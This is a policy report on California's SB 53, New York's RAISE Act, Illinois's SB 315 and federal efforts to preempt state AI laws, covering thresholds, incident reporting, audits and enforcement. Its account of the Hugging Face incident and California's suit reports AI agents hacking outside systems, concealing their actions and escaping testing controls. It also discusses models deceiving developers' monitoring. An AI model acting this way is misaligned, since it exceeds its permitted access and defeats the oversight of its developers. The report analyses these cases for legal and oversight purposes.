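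Most of SB 53's serious duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. A start-up that has raised billions but sells almost nothing does not count, however capable its model.

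| Duty or consequence | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarize catastrophic risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
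| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row means that a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no civil penalty under this law if it doesn't.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human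 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. If criminals closely directed a model in a cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion, the attack probably wouldn't qualify, because humans were supervising the model. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would also total $2 billion, but the law counts damage from each incident separately. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in a similar form.

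Because the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer may become outdated, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 1, 2027, whether to update them. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass any change.

### What developers must publish and report

The law requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish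 the new version and a justification.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that they can put this information in the "system card", the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

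Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders. This matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. For these models, large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report in writing. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

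Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, of which the law recognizes four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

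Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without an injury or a billion dollars in losses, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit deception. Under these definitions, if someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury.

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. A company that monitors its models badly therefore has longer to report an incident after it happens, because it discovers the incident later.

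The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken this law. Companies can't use contracts to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law. That protection is narrower because a developer can create a serious danger without breaking the law.

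Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. The law does not say how to count violations, which could affect the total penalty more than the maximum does.

The clause on federal standards came out of a dispute over whether developers should answer to several governments at once. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The legislature adopted a much narrower provision. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer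 can then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaking it becomes a violation of state law. The option covers only incident reporting, so developers must still publish a framework and transparency reports. Because guidance documents count, even a voluntary federal guideline could qualify, and a developer that opted in would then be legally bound to follow it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

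SB 53 sets no safety standard. California does not require a license to train or release a frontier model, and the law gives no official the power to stop a release. A company could find that its new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, publish a summary of that finding, and release the model the same day without violating SB 53, provided the company's own framework allowed it. Other laws might still apply.

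Supporters' best reply is that the law makes a company's own safety framework binding. Before 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its framework risked little beyond bad publicity. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer that releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published reports and complain if they don't match. Legislators did not have to know what a good safety test looks like, which they could not have known with much confidence in 2025.

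One objection to SB 53 is that it mostly ratified what companies were already doing. The legislature itself found that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", though it added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. On this view, SB 53 made an existing practice mandatory for the companies that least needed the requirement and let them decide what their frameworks would contain. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments, a demanding framework also creates more legal exposure than a vague one, which may lead companies to promise less.

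That worry has some support. In July 2026, KQED reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits. SB 53 can't be the only cause, since competition alone gives them enough reason to do this. The law also did not prevent these changes, because a developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The argument that SB 53 makes promises enforceable therefore holds only until a company revises them. This still has some value, because a company can't quietly ignore its framework for one inconvenient release, and critics can challenge the published justification.

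### The first year

The legislature's findings suggest that most large developers already had frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when the law took effect. People outside government can say little more than that with confidence, because the law requires companies to post their documents on their own websites and does not create a state register. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

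The contents of the state's files are also unknown. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page describes the duty to send summaries of risk from internal use, but the summaries, like the incident and whistleblower reports, are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymized totals for critical safety incidents each year, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

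The first public accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". There is no public record of any penalty under SB 53.

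The law's larger test came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in led to no known report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The incident had caused no deaths, and no one had claimed a billion dollars in damage. Mission Local concluded that the law had not covered similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

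Snow is clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth, deception that subverts a developer's monitoring, is a closer call. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, as KQED reported it did. Outside investigators reported in late August, after Snow had spoken, that the agents had concealed some of what they did. Whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment, which the company makes first when it decides whether to file a report.

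A wider reporting duty might not have made the Hugging Face attack public much sooner, since OpenAI announced it on July 21, days after it happened. It could have mattered more for earlier events. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and that another incident from that month, involving a German website, became public only when Reuters reported it in September.

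Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that more work remained, and he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose sister organization sponsored SB 53, argued that mandatory audits could have begun to prevent such failures. Audits might well have exposed weak monitoring beforehand. The kill switch would probably have helped less, because OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later and so would have had little reason to shut the model down sooner. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders, who had also opposed SB 1047, now called for a stronger SB 53.

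### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other incidents too, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

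The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

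The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. One allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to the conduct SB 53 penalizes. Bonta probably chose the older laws largely for their remedies. SB 53 offers fines of up to $1 million per violation, while he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. However, a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate safeguards for testing a frontier model, which no California statute defines.

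If Bonta wins, the state will have a power over AI testing under general law that the legislature left out of SB 53. Every developer in California would then have to guess what a court might find unreasonable. Companies that opposed SB 1047 as too burdensome could face requirements less predictable than that bill's.

### The auditing bills of September 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems and models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

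An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two sets of standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The minimum standards would have covered whether a system met existing California law, and the advanced standards whether it went substantially further. The commission would also have written procedures for suspending auditors. Newsom signed a version that put the work under an existing agency.

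Both laws regulate assessors, but developers can decline to be assessed. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they were involved with each model, but a developer can comply by reporting that they were not involved. Reporting no involvement may look worse from 2027, because the state will recognize assessors the developer could have hired. Insurers and large customers might start to ask for assessments, which is how voluntary certification has spread in other industries, but that could take years.

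The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, study its agents, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. They were competent, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. A registry that checks auditors' independence would not by itself have expanded what they could examine, since a developer that volunteers for an audit can usually decide what the auditor sees.

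## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That version was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 has no such ban, and most of its text follows California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which imposes most of the same duties and also requires outside audits.

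### From the June 2025 bill to the March 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes in 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

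| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended act of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | All frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
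| Harm addressed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Dangerous models | Test before release; no release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No ban; publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
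| Incident clock | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

A start-up that has spent $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty under the June bill. Under the amended act's new coverage test, it only has to publish a basic report with each model and report critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can't fine it for failing to do either. The amendment also dropped distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. Distillation can produce similar abilities with far less computation.

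Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the release ban. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable", as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out, so a company would have had to guess before each release how much risk a court would tolerate. But legislators could have defined the word or told an agency to define it. Instead they removed the ban, which was the only provision in the three states' laws that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

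The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, presented the outcome as a victory over the industry. He said in the governor's press release, carried by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that the law "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". It does require faster reporting and give the state more power to add rules. But it is weaker than California's law on this point: it has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

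### What New York requires from January 2027

The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer that complies with California's law therefore has most of the documents New York requires. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, which includes practically every commercial one.

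Under a new registration requirement, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, anyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. Nothing in the act lets the state refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous, though the requirement resembles a license. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which California does not do.

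The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus the unpaid fees. Over a full year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. A developer can ask for another schedule, but the state has to agree to it, whereas in California the developer chooses its own. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on April 30.

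A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay the deadline until it finished investigating. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, and a developer that has told the police must still send the state the 72-hour report. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

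The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own framework. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

New York also gave its regulator power to write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. Examples in the act include information about what happened after an incident and direct delivery of frameworks to the state. The regulator could therefore require considerably more than California does without new legislation, though a power over reporting is very unlikely to let it revive the release ban.

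### The offices that will enforce the RAISE Act

The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential company filings. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, with more staff to follow in the coming weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Gilman had been the top lawyer at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million, including computer systems, and says officials had not given the office's final size. The budget figure is secondhand, so it is only a rough guide.

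On November 10, the state opened the portal where large developers must register by January 1. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws, propose policy, and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring lawyers ten days after the announcement. In September, James had already asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The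 RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so workers who use the portal have to rely on general employment law if their employer retaliates.

New York is also funding the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center's initial funding was $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift from donors led by Binghamton alumnus Tom Secunda, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership.

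Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies the weakness in this plan: the center can study only what companies make public. Its researchers can test a released model as any customer can, probably more expertly, but they have no right to test models that a company uses only internally. For those models, DIGIT will have the developer's own summary. A specialist at Binghamton might notice that a summary leaves out an obvious test, but couldn't run it.

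### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

SB 315 uses the RAISE Act's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires a safety framework, transparency reports, a disclosure statement and incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. As in New York, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, only the attorney general can enforce them, and private citizens can't sue. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises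 the Bar on Frontier AI*. They must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who raise concerns, and send their officers and directors a quarterly summary.

Published accounts disagree about when most of these duties begin. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists only the disclosure statement and the ban on false statements for January 1, 2027, and puts frameworks, incident reports, and whistleblower protections a year later. The software vendor Carahsoft says incident reporting begins in 2027. CBS News reported that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but did not specify which duties moved. Several law firms give January 1, 2028 as a separate start date for the audits. That slightly favors 2027 for the other duties, since there would be little reason to single out the audits if nearly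 everything else began the same day. A cautious company would prepare for January 1, 2027.

### What an Illinois auditor can and cannot check

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a company becomes large enough, but the amended RAISE Act does not require audits. Illinois is the only one of the three states that does.

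The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the result, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than METR and Redwood Research were in when they studied the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI could set the limits of their work. An Illinois auditor who wanted earlier records could argue that the law required the developer to provide them. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

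The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must post a high-level summary for the public within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test how much each new model helps with biological weapons, and that it will add certain safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60. An auditor can ask for the experts' contract, the scores and the record of who approved the release, and compare the dates. If a model scored 70 and was released without the safeguards, the auditor can report it. The auditor couldn't fail the company for setting the limit at 60, even if 40 would have been wiser, or certify that the model is safe. If the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards",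 the auditor would have almost nothing to check.

The rest of the audit's scope is unclear. Skadden says the audit covers compliance with the whole act and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it covers only the requirements on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might never check whether a company filed its incident reports on time.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet is right that AI safety has no settled auditing standards, and the law's reference to generally accepted ones doesn't create any. But checking a company against its own written promises is less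 subjective than TechNet suggests. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. That comparison fits, and it implies the audits will mainly catch companies that break their promises.

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical developer that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $900 million in revenue in 2026 is a large frontier developer in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its staff learn that an unreleased model has deceived the company's monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt. On Thursday morning, the company's lawyers formally conclude that this is a critical safety incident.

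| | California | New York | Illinois, if the duty has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | February 16 | 9 a.m., February 4 | 9 a.m., February 4 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| If death or serious injury were imminent | Tell a suitable authority by 9 a.m., February 2 | The same, and still report to DIGIT | The same |
| Maximum penalty for a first failure to report | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
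| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York's deadline arrives just as the lawyers reach their formal conclusion. They might argue that the 72 hours began only then and end on Sunday, because the act lists both a formal conclusion and a reasonable belief as starting points, joined by "or". The National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. That seems right, since the reasonable-belief trigger would otherwise have no effect.

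If the company told nobody, its maximum fines for that first failure would total $2 million (about 0.22 percent of its revenue), or $3 million (0.33 percent) with Illinois. Publicly claiming that its monitoring had worked could be a separate violation in each state, and New York and Illinois could then ask for up to $3 million. The fines are small enough that the company probably worries more about reputational damage and a possible suit under older laws, like the one California brought against OpenAI.

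### Whether three states make a national standard

Crowell & Moring writes that the three laws have created "a de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting, and DLA Piper describes the standard as emerging. Illinois lawmakers made the same argument for their bill. WTOP News reports their estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but about 40 percent of the US AI market.

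The claim is mostly right for published documents, and it doesn't depend much on the 40 percent figure. A developer writes one framework and posts it on one website, where readers in every state can see it. Withholding a transparency report from the other 47 states would be expensive and pointless. The stricter terms may also spread, since a company that can report an incident in 72 hours for New York has little reason to run a slower procedure for California. Each company still sets its own limits on risk, so the national standard is a standard for disclosure.

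The three laws could also diverge. DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule, and Hochul is considering changes to the act, including kill switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Each change adds to the cost of operating nationally, which is the usual complaint about state regulation. That cost is now modest. If eight companies split a $10.4 million annual budget for DIGIT equally, each would pay $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation but only about 0.14 percent of the example company's revenue. A dozen states with their own regulators, fees, and auditors would be a heavier burden, though still a small one for a company spending billions on data centers.

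A better objection is that the agencies are short of expertise. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee little more than three months before the law takes effect, and Illinois will send its reports to an agency that mostly deals with disasters. The agencies can collect documents and enforce deadlines without machine-learning specialists, but they need specialists to judge whether a summary of internal risk is cause for alarm. New York has an advantage if DIGIT shares the confidential summaries with Binghamton's scientists.

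Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Reports on these models are exempt from New York's public records law, so officials in other states won't see them unless New York shares them. Narayan proposes sharing them through a secure channel on a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act permits this because DIGIT may send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and the shared documents remain exempt from disclosure under New York law.

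Sharing would come closer to a national system than three sets of filings do, but it would also increase the risk of leaks, because more offices would hold descriptions of models' dangerous abilities. Companies that expect wide circulation may also write vaguer summaries. The act leaves the choice to DIGIT, so an official in a state without such a law might learn of a serious incident only if DIGIT decides to share the information.

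## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois could write their own frontier AI laws because Congress had not written one. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Starting in 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration tried several times to use preemption, or something close to it, against state AI laws in general.

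Preemption is express when a statute specifies which state laws it overrides. It is implied when the statute has no such clause but a court finds that nobody could obey both laws or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so a state may require $15. If Congress had made it a ceiling, the state's $15 law would be void.

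The power to preempt state law has to come from Congress. An agency can do so by rule only if Congress gave it the power to make that rule, and a president cannot do so by announcing a policy.

### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium would have preempted every state AI law except generally applicable ones and put "essentially nothing" in their place.

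The moratorium had the soundest legal basis of all the attempts, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and expressly preempt state law when it does. It was vulnerable because it came with no federal AI rules. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not dictate to state legislatures. The moratorium looks somewhat like that law. Defenders could have answered that the moratorium gave companies a right to operate free of state rules, like the one Congress gave airlines in 1978, and they would probably have won.

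On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws before any court had to rule on it. Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than the margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, voted with the majority, but in March 2026 she released a draft bill that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

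### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress through *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. The only state law he named was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which bans "algorithmic discrimination". He mentioned neither SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September, nor the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eight days after the order.

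The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information.

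The commerce argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A frontier AI law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would probably survive on the same reasoning. The argument from existing federal regulations is even weaker for catastrophic risk, because Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty, leaving nothing for a state law to conflict with.

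The First Amendment argument should worry the three states most, because their laws consist largely of disclosure duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. California could reply that courts give governments more room to require factual statements about a product, and that a test result on biological weapons is closer to a safety label than to an opinion about hate speech. That seems right for test results, but a company's summary of its own catastrophic risk involves more judgment, so a court might treat it differently.

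The order also told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with onerous AI laws. The money comes from BEAD, a program that pays states to build broadband networks, and consists of the "non-deployment" funds that some states will have left after construction. Other agencies were to consider attaching a similar condition to their discretionary grants, under which a state that already had such a law could sign an agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The condition on BEAD money is open to legal challenge because Congress sets the terms of federal grants and did not mention AI laws when it created the program. The administration evidently knew this, since the condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

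Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows his objections to each federal move. He is right that the order changed no state law, but a state facing a federal lawsuit and the loss of a grant may give up a law it could have defended in court.

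The instruction that best fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act was for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's 90-day period would start only when the Commerce Department published the department's list. The commission regulates communications networks, and no statute clearly gives it power over companies that train models, so such a standard would have faced a serious challenge of its own.

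### The March framework and the FTC's theory

Trump had also asked his advisers for a legislative recommendation, and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that called on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order had ruled out preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The framework has no legal force, but its approach is sound because only Congress can expressly preempt state law. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed it but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

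Trump had given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11 to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws. On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The argument for federal preemption is roughly as follows. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a model's most accurate answer treats two groups differently, and a state makes the company change that answer to avoid discrimination, the new answer is less truthful and the company deceives its users by giving it. The company can't obey both laws, so the federal one prevails.

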